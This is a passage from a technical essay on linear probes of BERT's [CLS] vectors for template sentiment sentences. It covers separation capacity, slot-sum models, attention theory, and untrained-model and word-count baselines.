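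The figure of 10^−3355 rules out the possibility that the sentiment labels are unrelated to the [CLS] vectors and the probe separated them only because it had enough adjustable parameters. It is compatible with any relationship between labels and vectors, including one that exists simply because the label depends on a word in the sentence and attention has mixed that word into the vector.

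## What if the examples are built from a few words?

Marion and colleagues combined a few short word lists in every possible way, so their 15,552 training sentences contain few different words. Sentences that share most of their words may have closely related [CLS] vectors, with many linear dependences among them. Cover's theorem assumes there are no dependences beyond those the dimension forces. The argument against random labels still holds, but the reuse of words allows other explanations for a perfect score.

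### Points that are not in general position

Häberle and Bölcskei extended Cover's count to vectors in any arrangement. Their result uses the rank r, which is the number of dimensions the vectors span, and the Kruskal rank s, which is the largest number such that every set of s vectors is linearly independent. If r and s are equal, exactly C(N, s) labellings are separable. If s is smaller than r, the number of separable labellings lies between C(N, s) and C(N, r).

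For three points on a line, a fourth point off it, and a probe with a bias, r is 3 and s is 2, so the limits on the number of separable labellings are 8 and 14. No hyperplane can put the middle of the three points on one side and both its neighbours on the other, so only six of the eight labellings of those three are separable. The fourth point can go in either class each time, which makes the true number 12.

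The earlier figure of 2.2 × 10^−3355 for BERT is an upper limit, because it assumed that the vectors span the full 769 dimensions. If they span fewer, the chance of separating random labels is even smaller. The separation capacity also shrinks. Vectors that fill a 50-dimensional subspace have a capacity of 100 points for a probe without a bias, however many coordinates each vector has. Random labels are therefore harder to separate when the examples come from templates, even though such data may look easier.

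### Labels that belong to words

The deciding adjective sets the label, so every sentence with "nice" in the deciding slot has the same label. If there were six deciding adjectives, there would be only 2^6 = 64 ways to label the sentences, compared with 2^15,552 if each sentence could be labelled independently.

Rotondo and colleagues count separable labellings under this kind of restriction, both for pairs of points that share a label and for larger groups. A hyperplane keeps a group together if it misses the shape that has the group's points as corners, which is a line segment for two points and a triangle for three. For p pairs of points in d dimensions, the average number of separable labellings, D(p, d), follows the rule

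D(p+1, d) = ψ D(p, d) + D(p, d−1) + (1 − ψ) D(p, d−2).

Here ψ is the probability that a random hyperplane through the origin leaves both members of a pair on the same side. If the angle between them is θ, ψ equals 1 − θ/180°. If the members coincide, ψ is 1 and the rule becomes Cover's, applied to pairs instead of points. The capacity is about 2/(3 − 2ψ) pairs per dimension. At an angle of 60°, this is about 1.2 pairs, or 2.4 points, per dimension.

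Chung studied much larger groups, such as all the views of one dog, and found that the capacity depends on a group's effective radius and dimension. In the basic versions of both theories, the groups lie in random positions relative to each other. Template sentences are more orderly, with the same cities, dogs and adverbs appearing in both the "nice" and the "dirty" sentences. The two groups could therefore be near-copies of one shape, side by side, and a hyperplane could then separate them easily even if each group were large.

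### A vector that is a sum over slots

Suppose that a sentence's vector is a sum with one contribution from each slot:

x = u₁(word in slot 1) + u₂(word in slot 2) + … + u_k(word in slot k).

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) calls such vectors decomposable. The words' contributions are not unique, since adding a fixed vector to every contribution in one slot and subtracting it from every contribution in another leaves all the sentence vectors unchanged. The sentence vectors do determine the differences between contributions in the same slot, and the proof below uses only those differences.

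Five slots with six possible words each give 6^5 = 7,776 sentences. One of these serves as the reference sentence, with vector x₀. Replacing a word in it adds to x₀ the difference between the new word's contribution and the old one's. Each slot has five such differences, so there are 25 in all, and every sentence's vector is x₀ plus some of them. The 7,776 vectors therefore lie in a space of at most 25 dimensions.

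Now assume that the 25 differences are linearly independent. This is true whenever the 30 contributions are affinely independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to one. Pick any slot and give each of its six words a label y of +1 or −1, in any way at all. Because the differences are linearly independent, some weight vector w has whatever dot products with them we like. Choose w so that

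- for each new word in the chosen slot, w · (its difference) = y(new word) − y(reference word);
- for the 20 differences in the other slots, the dot product is 0.

Then set the bias to b = y(reference word) − w·x₀. The score of any sentence is

w·x + b = y(reference word) + [y(word) − y(reference word)] = y(word).

Every sentence scores exactly +1 or −1, matching its label. The argument works for any labels and any number of sentences, so all 64 labellings of the slot's words are separable over all 7,776 sentences.

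The probe has only 26 adjustable numbers here, or one for every 299 sentences. By Häberle and Bölcskei's limit, at most 2.3 × 10^72 of the 6.4 × 10^2340 possible labellings of the sentences are separable, so random sentence labels would have a less than 4 × 10^−2269 chance of being separable. But any labels a researcher gave the six words, including random ones, are certain to be separable, even though this result is far more impressive than BERT's when judged by the number of sentences per dimension.

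There are 20 ways to put three of the six words in each class. If the words are three favourable and three unfavourable adjectives, two of the 20 correspond to sentiment (one is the other reversed). A researcher could instead call "nice", "dirty" and "cute" positive and the other three negative, and the probe would still score 100%. The same goes for the six animals. To judge whether a perfect score could arise from arbitrary word labels, we need to count distinct words rather than sentences.

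In the smallest case, two slots with two words each, the four vectors form a parallelogram, and only the diagonal labellings are not linearly separable, as with the earlier square. With three slots of two words, the eight sentences are the corners of a (possibly slanted) cube. Of the 256 labellings of a cube's corners, 104 are separable, compared with 128 for eight points in general position. The 104 include every labelling that depends on a single slot.

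Marion and colleagues used two templates, with the deciding adjective in a different slot in each. The proof extends to both templates together if each has its own contributions. For example, if each template has slots with 6, 6, 6, 6, 3 and 2 options, there are 23 differences per template and one more between the templates, or 47 in total. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, more than enough for 47 independent directions.

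### When words interact

BERT's vectors are surely not exact sums. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024) splits any set of vectors like these into contributions from single factors and from interactions between two or more factors. The interaction between two factors is zero exactly when analogies form a parallelogram, as in "woman" − "man" = "queen" − "king". Two slots in a template interact if changing "nice" to "dirty" moves the vector differently in a sentence about a dog than in one about a cat.

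The proof still works if the interactions are small. Without them, the probe gives every sentence a score of exactly +1 or −1, so it can fail to separate the classes only if interactions shift some sentence's score by at least 1.

Interactions that point in new directions make more labellings separable. Five slots form ten pairs, and with six words per slot each pair can add 25 directions, which brings the original 25 to 275. If all 275 are linearly independent, the earlier proof covers any labelling that depends on the words in two slots. Each pair of slots has 2^36, or about 69 billion, such labellings. Interactions among three slots could add another 1,250 directions, but these can't all be linearly independent in 768 dimensions, so the guarantee doesn't extend to every labelling that depends on three slots.

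### What the templates do rule out

The templates rule out one simple explanation, that the [CLS] vector is a sum of word contributions that ignores word position. If "nice" and "dirty" swap sentences, such a sum stays the same but the label flips, so the sum can't determine the label, for the same reason that word counts can't.

Suppose both adjective slots are filled from the same list, half of it favourable. In half of the training sentences, the two adjectives have opposite sentiments. Swapping the adjectives in any of these sentences gives another training sentence with the opposite label but the same order-blind sum. A classifier that sees only this sum gets exactly one of each pair right, so its accuracy can't exceed 75%. The probes on BERT scored 100%, so the [CLS] vector must carry some information about which adjective was in which slot.

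This argument depends on the two lists overlapping. Marion and colleagues use the same tag, [SENTIMENT ADJ], for both slots and give one set of example adjectives, which suggests a single list, but the paper doesn't print the words for each slot. An order-blind sum can't score perfectly if even one favourable and one unfavourable adjective appear in both slots. If the lists shared no words, it could reach 100%, because a probe could give weight only to the adjectives that describe animals.

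But the vector doesn't need to contain much information about order. The adjective for the city is always the fourth word, and the deciding adjective always comes later, so BERT's position vectors allow "nice" to contribute differently in each position. A probe could classify every example correctly from a sum of these contributions, even if the vector didn't represent which noun each adjective describes.

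### Word identity or sentiment?

A linear probe could score perfectly on the training set whether the [CLS] vector encodes only which adjective determines the label or encodes whether that adjective is favourable. Testing the probe on sentences with new adjectives can help distinguish the two cases.

If the vector records only word identity, a new adjective adds a contribution in a direction that the training labels don't constrain. The probe would put most sentences with that adjective on the same side, which would be the correct side only by chance. If the vector has a general sentiment direction and the probe uses it, accuracy on new adjectives should stay near the 95% of the baseline test, which kept the familiar adjectives. It was 64%, so much of what the probes used was specific to the training adjectives.

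The probe's 64% accuracy is 14 points above chance, which could be a sign of sentiment, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the 3,072 test sentences were independent. In that case, the standard error would be 0.9 percentage points, and 64% would be more than 15 standard errors above chance. But if the probe tends to get all the sentences with a given adjective right or all of them wrong, the relevant sample size is the number of new adjectives.

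Marion and colleagues don't state that number, but the sizes of the test sets suggest it. There are 4,608 sentences with familiar adjectives and 3,072 with new ones, and the new sentence pattern has 144 and 96. Both ratios are 3 to 2, which would fit six familiar and four new adjectives in the deciding slot if the other slots kept the same number of options. With four new adjectives, a probe that guessed at random for each one would get at least three right 31% of the time, and its accuracy would have a standard error of 25 percentage points.

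The 64% is an average over 12 layers, which somewhat reduces the role of luck. But the layers are far from independent, because each one adds to the vector from the layer before, and all 12 probes used the same few adjectives.

The two tests with the new pattern are even harder to interpret. If the same guess about the lists is right, each adjective appears in 24 sentences in each test. Getting one more adjective right would then raise the score by 17 points on the 144-sentence test and by 25 points on the 96-sentence test, far more than the five-point gap between the two tests with unseen adjectives.

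The new pattern contains only one sentiment adjective, so with familiar adjectives a probe could get every sentence right by adding up the words and ignoring their order. The probes scored only 75%, which supports the earlier suggestion that they relied partly on the adjective's position in the training templates, or on the words around it.

BERT's [CLS] vector may still have a general direction for sentiment. The probes may have missed it because the training labels don't favour a separating hyperplane that also works for new adjectives. Training on more adjectives would make this less likely, because a hyperplane that relies on the peculiarities of individual words would have to fit more words.

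A probe could also reach high accuracy on new adjectives without attention having built a representation of sentiment. Marion and colleagues cite earlier work that found linear structure in the learned token vectors, before any attention. If "nice" and "lovely" already have similar vectors at layer 0, attention only has to copy them into [CLS] for a probe trained on one to work on the other. Training a probe on the adjectives' layer-0 vectors and testing it on the same new adjectives would show how much of the transfer was already possible before attention.

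### Designing a dataset with independent examples

The slot model lets us calculate how much a full set of combinations adds. The calculation uses a table with one row per sentence and one column for each word in each slot, with a 1 wherever the sentence has that word in that slot and a 0 elsewhere. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) identifies the rank of this table as the key requirement for recovering all the contributions from the observed vectors. For five slots of six words, the table has 7,776 rows and 30 columns, but its rank is 26 because each slot's six columns add up to 1 in every row.

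In an exact slot sum, 26 well-chosen sentences, such as the reference sentence and its 25 one-word changes, therefore determine the vectors of all the others. A probe that scores those 26 sentences exactly +1 or −1 according to the word in one slot also classifies the remaining 7,750 correctly, whatever labels the words have. Testing on a random held-out fifth of the sentences would then add no new information, since every word in them would also have appeared in training.

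A better design splits the data by word. With 100 deciding adjectives, for example, a researcher could hold out ten at a time and fit the probe to sentences with the other 90, so that each adjective is tested once by a probe fitted without it. The standard error should be based on the 100 adjectives. At chance level it would be about five percentage points, so an accuracy of 64% would be almost three standard errors above chance.

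We can still use Cover's count if we count words instead of sentences. A hyperplane that separates all the sentences also separates any selection that contains one sentence per adjective. If the adjectives are labelled arbitrarily, the chance of separating all the sentences is therefore at most Cover's figure for one point per adjective. For six adjectives and 769 adjustable numbers, this upper limit is 1, so it rules nothing out. It falls to one half only at 1,538 adjectives, which is probably far more than a template about animals could use.

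Reducing the number of dimensions is easier than finding so many adjectives. The researcher could keep only the 20 directions in which the [CLS] vectors vary most, chosen without looking at the labels. A probe on these has 21 adjustable numbers. If the researcher labeled 100 adjectives by coin toss, the chance that the probe could separate all their sentences would be at most the chance of getting fewer than 21 heads in 99 tosses, about one in a billion. A perfect score on the real labels would then be strong evidence that the probe was not just fitting arbitrary labels for the words. A control task with random word labels tests that possibility directly.

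It also helps to choose a label that no single slot determines. Suppose that the second sentence can say that the dog "is" or "is not" nice or dirty, and that "not dirty" counts as positive. In an exact slot sum,

x(is, nice) + x(is not, dirty) = x(is not, nice) + x(is, dirty).

If the negation and the adjective each added a fixed vector to [CLS], the two positive sentences would have the same midpoint as the two negative ones, and no hyperplane could separate them. A probe that classifies all four correctly would therefore prove that the negation and the adjective interact in the [CLS] vector. The interaction might still be specific to each adjective, so this test also needs many adjectives, with some held out of the probe's training set.

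## How does attention make the [CLS] vector separable?

A sum with one contribution per slot is enough for a perfect score, as long as "nice" contributes something different in the second sentence than in the first. Attention can produce such a sum in a single layer because it weights the tokens before adding them, and the weights can depend on each word's position.

### One step from the [CLS] position

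At layer 0, the [CLS] vector is the same for every input, so each head in BERT's first layer also computes the same [CLS] query every time. Each token's score, the scaled dot product of this query with the token's key, is therefore a linear function of the token's vector x. We can write it as k·x, where k is a fixed direction that belongs to the head. (The key's bias adds the same constant to every score, which cancels in the next step.)

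Softmax turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The head then passes the weighted sum of the values through its output map and adds the result to the [CLS] vector.

BERT receives the text "The city is dirty. My brown dog is very nice." as 14 tokens, including [CLS], two full stops and the [SEP] token that marks the end of the passage. Suppose a head's direction k gives 3 points to any sentiment adjective and 3 points to any position in the second sentence. A token's vector is the sum of a word part and a position part, so the points add. "Nice" scores 6, "dirty" scores 3, the other six tokens of the second sentence score 3 each, and the remaining six tokens score 0.

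The exponentials of 6, 3 and 0 are about 403, 20 and 1. Dividing each by the sum over all tokens gives "nice" 73% of the attention weight and "dirty" 3.7%. If the value vectors have an entry that is +1 for "nice", −1 for "dirty" and 0 for everything else, this head adds about 0.70 to the same entry of the [CLS] vector. When the two adjectives swap places, it adds about −0.70, so a linear probe can tell the two sentences apart.

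A plain average of the token vectors can't do this, even with position vectors added, because it equals the average word vector plus the average position vector, and swapping two words changes neither. Attention can, because softmax turns sums of scores into products of weights. In the example, being a sentiment adjective multiplies a token's weight by 20, and so does being in the second sentence.

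The head doesn't even need to pick out the deciding adjective. Suppose it ignores the words and gives every token in the second sentence twice the weight of a token in the first. With adjectives worth +1 or −1, the second one always outweighs the first, so the total has the right sign. If some adjectives have stronger values than others, the ratio of the weights only has to exceed the ratio between the strongest and the weakest. Perfect separation of the template sentences therefore requires little more than a head that favours later positions. (BERT also rescales each vector before and after this step, which the example ignores.)

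### Single-location regression

The mathematical part of the paper by Marion and colleagues studies a harder problem, in which the deciding token can be anywhere and only its content gives it away. They call it single-location regression. Each input is a sequence of L tokens X₁, …, X_L, each with d entries, and the output is

Y = X_J · v* + noise,

where J is the place of the deciding token and varies from one input to the next. The direction v* carries the answer. Another direction, k*, marks the token. The deciding token is shifted by √(d/2) along k*, with random variation of variance γ² in every direction, while all other tokens are pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

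For d = 80 and γ² = 1/2, the deciding token's dot product with k* is about 6.3, give or take 0.7, while the other tokens' dot products are about 0, give or take 1. Someone who knew k* could easily find the deciding token. This choice of γ² also makes the expected squared length of every token equal to d, so the deciding token doesn't stand out by its length.

In the paper's illustration, k* encodes both whether a token expresses sentiment and whether it is in the second sentence, and v* encodes whether the sentiment is favourable. The adjective describing the city can then have a large component along v* without affecting the output.

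If k* and v* are known, the obvious method is to find the token with the largest score along k* and read off its value along v*. Replacing "the largest" with softmax gives a predictor that can be trained:

softmax(λXk)ᵀXv = α₁(X₁·v) + α₂(X₂·v) + … + α_L(X_L·v).

Here X is the table with one token per row, α₁, …, α_L are the softmax weights, and λ determines how strongly they are concentrated on the highest-scoring token.

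A linear probe on BERT's first layer computes a very similar score. If the probe has weights w, and M is the matrix that combines a head's value and output maps, the head contributes the sum of αⱼ(w·Mxⱼ) to the score. This is the same formula with v = Mᵀw. The frozen model fixes k, while the researcher chooses v by fitting the probe, though M limits which values of v are possible.

### Why linear predictors fail on this task

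A linear predictor on the raw tokens can have separate weights for every position, but the weights can't change from one input to the next. If the deciding token is equally likely to be anywhere, the best it can do is to give every position a small multiple of v*. Marion and colleagues prove that its mean squared error is then

ε² + γ² − γ⁴/(γ² + L − 1),

where ε² is the variance of the noise in Y, which no predictor can remove. Always predicting zero gives ε² + γ². With γ² = 1/2 and ten tokens, the best linear predictor therefore removes only 5% of the avoidable error, and with 100 tokens it removes 0.5%. If the deciding token is always in the same place, the task becomes ordinary linear regression and the linear predictor is optimal.

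The attention predictor replaces softmax with a simpler function, erf, which rises from −1 to 1 and acts on each token separately. With k = k* and v = v*, the error provably approaches ε² as d grows, as long as L is much smaller than d and λ lies in the right range. For example, when d = 10,000, L = 10 and λ = 0.025, the deciding token's score is about 1.8, and erf(1.8) is 0.99, so the token contributes almost its full value. The other nine tokens have scores near zero, where erf is nearly linear, and their contributions are small and random in sign. Together they add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.085. A purely linear function could not both keep the deciding token at full strength and keep the others small in this way.

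The model must still learn k* and v* from data. Gradient descent provably recovers both directions from almost any starting point where k is orthogonal to v* and v, and v is orthogonal to k*. Choosing such a point requires knowing k* and v*, but random directions in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. In simulations from random starting points, training succeeded when λ decreased over time. With λ fixed at 0.9, the learned k reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with k*.

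### A full layer with an untrained summary token

Marion and colleagues also trained a complete transformer layer on the task, with softmax attention, a feed-forward network and the usual rescaling of vectors. They put an extra, untrained token with random entries in front of each sequence. A linear map predicted Y from this token's output alone, so attention had to move the information needed for the prediction there. They used sequences of ten tokens with d = 80 and trained for 8,000 steps on batches of 128 new sequences, about a million in all. They repeated the experiment 20 times.

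The layer solved the task. The product of its query and key matrices had one singular value about a million times larger than the next, so the head compared tokens along practically a single direction, which matched k*. The path from a token's value through the feed-forward network to the prediction matched v*.

The [CLS] token can start as a random fixed vector, because the trained query matrix can turn it into whatever query the task requires.

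When the output depended on two tokens, each with its own pair of directions, a simplified predictor with two heads still reached a low error, but each head aligned only partly with one pair. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses how heads divide such work. In its model, the attention layer has to output the deciding token itself, and the direction that marks this token varies between inputs. All heads first learn the average of these directions, which takes a number of examples proportional to the dimension D. They begin to specialise after a number proportional to D log D. Heads that remain redundant add noise, because softmax weights must sum to one even if a head has nothing useful to attend to.

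### Why softmax suits the problem

The theorems with erf do not establish how well softmax performs. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* that softmax attention can reach the lowest error possible for any predictor on this kind of task.

Suppose the deciding token's score along k* is normally distributed with mean √ν, the other scores have mean 0, and all have a standard deviation of 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that token j is the deciding one, given the scores s₁, …, s_L, is proportional to e^(√ν·sⱼ). Dividing each of these exponentials by their sum gives the softmax weights. The best prediction is the average of the tokens' values along v*, weighted by these probabilities. Softmax attention computes this average when k = √ν k* and v = v*.

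Duranthon and colleagues compare this with linear attention, which gives each token a weight of 1 plus its score. On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, the best linear attention has an error of

1 − [L + ν(L − 1)] / [L² + ν(L − 1)].

With ten tokens and ν = 100, the deciding token's mean score is ten standard deviations above the others', but linear attention has an error of 0.09. As the signal gets stronger, linear attention's error falls only in proportion to 1/ν, while softmax attention's falls exponentially.

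The gap between softmax and linear attention widens when sequences vary in length. Suppose nothing marks the deciding token and sequences have one, two or three tokens with equal probability. The best strategy is to average the tokens. Softmax attention can do this at every length because its weights always sum to one, and its error is 0.39. Linear attention has to use the same scale at every length and has an error of 0.50. If all sequences had the same length, the two errors would be equal.

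These figures assume unlimited data. With finite training sets, softmax attention is no longer optimal, but it still beat linear attention in every setting the researchers tested. Their formula for this case agreed closely with simulations, though it relies on the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics.

Very long inputs can weaken the advantage. *Attention-based PCA* (2026) shows that softmax attention behaves like a linear operator when the tokens are normally distributed and the input is long enough. A single token's share of the attention also shrinks as the input grows. If its score is 5 and all others are 0, it has 148 times the weight of any other token. That gives it 60% of the total weight among 100 other tokens, but only 1.5% among 10,000. To keep the same share, its score has to rise as the input gets longer.

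### How strong the signal must be

Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, work out how fast. Their task is yes-or-no classification, which is closer to the BERT experiment than predicting a number is. Negative examples are pure noise. In positive examples, R of the L tokens also contain a fixed signal direction multiplied by a strength θ, and the positions of those tokens vary. They give the example of a medical scan, where each token is a patch of the image and a lesion may appear in any patch.

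They compare linear classifiers on three representations: the average of the tokens, all the tokens joined into one long vector, and a softmax-weighted sum, which they liken to a [CLS] vector. Averaging shrinks the signal to θR/L and the noise in any direction to 1/√L, so the signal-to-noise ratio is θR/√L. For a fixed R, the error vanishes in long sequences only if θ grows faster than √L. Joining the tokens has the same requirement, because the signal's position isn't known in advance.

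With attention, a θ that stays above √(2 log L) by some fixed percentage is enough. The largest of L standard normal numbers is about √(2 log L), so a stronger signal stands out even from the most extreme noise. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens raises √L from 10 to 100, but √(2 log L) only from 3.0 to 4.3.

This result depends on softmax. Barnfield and colleagues prove that the required signal returns to √L for a broad class of functions that, like erf, act on each token separately. The earlier theorem with erf is consistent with this because it assumes a signal of √(d/2) and far fewer tokens than dimensions, which makes the signal much larger than √L.

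### How many examples stay separable

The researchers then calculate the capacity of each representation, which extends Cover's result of two points per dimension to data with a real signal. They fit the query with two steps of gradient descent on one part of the data and freeze it. They then train a linear probe on the frozen attention layer by fitting a linear classifier to the attention-pooled vectors of the remaining data.

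The capacity formulas are a conjecture because the derivation includes a heuristic step, but they agree well with simulations in 2,000 dimensions. In the simulation, each example has two tokens, and 30% of the examples are positive. In positive examples, one of the tokens carries a signal of strength 2. The query has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the signal. The table gives capacities in examples per entry of a single token's vector, and its two numerical values follow from the conjectured formula.

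| Representation | Entries in the vector | Signal needed in long sequences | Capacity in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | d | More than order √L | About 3 |
| Softmax-weighted sum | d | Just above √(2 log L) | Between the other two |
| All tokens side by side | L × d | More than order √L | About 6 |

Concatenating the L token vectors always gives exactly L times the capacity of averaging them, because the concatenated vector has L times as many entries. The two methods therefore have the same capacity per adjustable weight. Attention separates more examples than averaging does with the same number of weights, which suggests that it moves the two classes further apart.

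If there is no signal and the classes are equal in size, the formula for the average gives 2 examples per dimension, as Cover's theorem does. For equal classes to stay separable at the 20 examples per dimension of the BERT experiment, θR/√L has to be about 4, which means that the centres of the two classes are four standard deviations apart. Such classes still overlap slightly, so even the best linear classifier would get 2.3% of new examples wrong, and a probe at the limit of separability would get about 5% wrong. BERT's vectors aren't normally distributed around two centres, so the similarity to the 5% error on the baseline test may be a coincidence. But the calculation shows that a probe can get a perfect training score even with 20 examples per dimension and classes that overlap slightly.

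### When attention does worse than averaging

All of attention's advantages depend on the query. Barnfield and colleagues find that when the query is weakly aligned with the signal, the attention-pooled vector has a lower capacity than the average-pooled vector, and the classifier can make more errors on new examples even with unlimited training data for the final stage.

Unequal weights increase the noise. For independent tokens, the noise variance of a weighted sum is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Five equal weights of 0.2 give 0.20, while one weight of 0.6 and four of 0.1 give 0.40. If the large weight usually falls on the token with the signal, the stronger signal outweighs the added noise. If it falls on a random token, the noise variance doubles and the signal is no stronger on average.

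Two gradient steps are often enough to align the query with the signal, and the alignment improves with more examples. But if the learning rates are badly chosen, the query can point away from the signal, so attention suppresses the tokens it should select.

### From one layer to BERT

The one-layer models describe BERT's first layer best, because the [CLS] query is the same for every input only in that layer. From the second layer on, the query depends on the sentence, and the other tokens' vectors already contain information about their neighbours. Marion and colleagues note that studying the summary token's output alone is valid for a single layer but not for a stack of them. Their theory also assumes independent tokens and a fixed sequence length, but the tokens in a sentence depend on each other and sentences vary in length.

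Only some of BERT's attention heads come close to selecting a single token. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads in the smaller BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens in *What Does BERT Look At?*. Some heads depend strongly on position. Five heads, including one in the first layer, put more than half of their weight on the next token on average. Other heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that no word gets more than about 10%, so their output is close to a plain average of the tokens' vectors.

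The [CLS] token attends especially broadly in the last layer. Clark and colleagues measured an attention entropy of 3.89 nats there, equivalent to dividing the weight equally among about 49 tokens. They attribute this to next-sentence prediction, which requires a summary of the whole input. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to [SEP]. Changing that attention has little effect on BERT's output, so they suspect that heads attend to [SEP] when their usual function doesn't apply.

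A probe can be perfect on the template sentences even when attention is broad, because a moderate preference for later positions is enough. The theorems show that attention can also solve single-location regression, where the relevant token can be identified only by its content, but the BERT experiment doesn't test whether the [CLS] token does this.

The theoretical models also learn their attention weights from the task's labels. BERT's pretraining included no sentiment labels, and the probe can't adjust the model's queries and keys. The theory therefore explains how a first-layer head could make sentiment separable, but not why pretraining would produce such a head.

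## Did training put the information there?

A head can make sentiment separable without pretraining. The words of a template sentence determine its label, so the input contains the information before BERT processes it. Attention then moves part of every token's vector into [CLS], whatever the weights are. To show that training explains the probe's success, researchers need to compare its score with what it would score on an untrained model, on the words alone, or with meaningless labels.

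### What an untrained BERT would pass on

Before training, all the weights in a model of BERT's size, including the token vectors, are random numbers. With BERT's usual starting values, a typical first-layer attention head will by chance give one position about a quarter more weight than another.

These chance preferences may be enough for the probe, because it can combine heads. Suppose one head gives the city's adjective a weight of 0.06 and the deciding adjective 0.09, while another gives them 0.08 and 0.07. Eight times the first head's output minus six times the second's gives the city's adjective a total weight of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 and the deciding adjective 0.72 − 0.42 = 0.30. Each head also passes the words through its own random value map, but a head's value vectors have 64 entries and the templates contain only a few dozen words, so the probe can usually find weights that give each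 word the required score. With 12 heads, it can also handle the few positions where the deciding adjective appears.

An untrained BERT would therefore probably make the 15,552 training sentences linearly separable too, though perhaps with a narrow margin that only a linear program would detect.

Random layers can even make inseparable points linearly separable. In the XOR labelling of the square, the missing third coordinate was the product of the first two. A unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives this product at the four corners, and a large random layer is likely to contain units that do something similar. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) studies when a random network makes two sets of points linearly separable with high probability.

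The test with unseen adjectives would be more informative than the training score. If the token vectors are random, "lovely" is no closer to "nice" than to "dirty", so the average accuracy over many untrained models has to be 50%. BERT scored 64%, but if the test contains only four new adjectives, as the sizes of the test sets suggest, individual untrained models would vary widely, and quite a few might reach 64% by luck. A researcher would need to test many sets of random weights to find out how many.

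A variant of this control keeps the trained token vectors and randomises only the layers. If such a model also reached 64%, the trained layers would have added nothing to the transfer.

### Results from untrained transformers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

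The test fits the same kind of probe to the trained model and to B copies with random weights. The p-value is

(1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

One of the experiments used bert-base-uncased, the model that Marion and colleagues probed, on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The probes predicted sentiment from the average of the token vectors. Their accuracy on held-out sentences was well above chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the 100 random models at any layer. The trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers.

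Unlike the template experiment, this one used averaged vectors and natural sentences. It may also have missed real differences, because each probe had 769 parameters and only about 900 training sentences, so it could separate almost any labelling of them and probably fitted a lot of noise. The experiment still shows why 50% is the wrong baseline for judging what training contributed.

In a second experiment, the probes predicted each word's part of speech, and only those on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random models. The other layers also contain this information, but a linear probe can already read much of it from the token vectors, and can still do so after the vectors pass through random layers.

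A third experiment kept the trained token vectors of Pythia-160m, a small language model, and randomised its layers. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They explained about 45% of the variation using the token vectors alone and about 38% using the output of the random layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on the random layers.

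Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a much larger gap in *Probing via Prompting*, where they fitted linear probes for part of speech to GPT-2 and to a copy with random weights. Accuracy was 89.6% on the trained model and 38.8% on the random one. Always choosing the most common tag would have scored 12.6%. They trained each probe for only one pass through the data, which may have lowered accuracy more on the random vectors.

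*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar comparison for newer models. Its method searches a model's vectors for interpretable features without fitting a probe, and scores them on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Trained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B scored 0.76 to 0.84, and versions with random weights scored 0.60 to 0.68. The paper attributes the random models' scores to similarities between token vectors that survive random layers. It used only one set of random weights per model, so it doesn't show how much the random models' scores vary from one set to another.

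Probing copies of a model saved at different stages of training can show when the information appears. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) fitted probes to saved copies of Pythia-6.9B to predict whether the surrounding text was true. The probes improved steadily as the model trained, even after its recall of the facts had levelled off.

Training matters most when the model has to compute the label. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers. Some had to output the sum one digit at a time, starting with the units, and others had to output it as a single token. The researchers then fitted linear probes to the vector at the equals sign. In the digit-by-digit models, the probes could read the units digit, but their accuracy on the tens and hundreds stayed near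 chance at every layer. In the single-token models, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer.

The two numbers being added determine all the digits of the sum, so both kinds of model received the same information. The probes could recover only the digits that training required at that point. The template sentences are much easier, since finding the label only requires looking up one word in the second sentence.

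### Word counts as a baseline

A classifier that uses only word counts shows how well the labels can be predicted from the input without BERT. It ignores word order, so it would get only 75% of the training sentences right if both adjective slots use the same list and half the adjectives in that list are favourable. BERT's score of 100% is above this baseline.

If the baseline counts the words of the first and second sentences separately, it also captures position and can reach 100% on the training set. This classifier would also do better than BERT's probes on some of the tests. In the training set, every animal and adverb occurs equally often with both labels, so logistic regression gives these words a weight of zero. Replacing them in the baseline test therefore doesn't change the classifier's predictions, and it scores 100%, compared with 95% for BERT's probes. It also scores 100% on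 the new pattern with familiar adjectives, where BERT's probes averaged 75%.

When the adjectives are unseen, the simple classifier has no weights for them, so it gives every sentence the same answer and scores 50%. The results on unseen adjectives, 64% and 69%, are therefore the only ones in the experiment that are higher than this classifier could score.

The baseline's ability to generalize depends on how it represents position. If it had a separate column for each word at each exact position, it would still classify the training set perfectly but could fail on the new pattern, where the adjective may appear in a position it never occupied in training.

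Recent probing studies often include a word baseline. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) probes language models for moral distinctions that depend on how words combine, and requires a probe to beat a classifier based on weighted word counts by at least ten percentage points. The baseline in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead counts three- to five-character sequences, so it can also pick up word endings and other fragments.

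### Arbitrary labels for sentences

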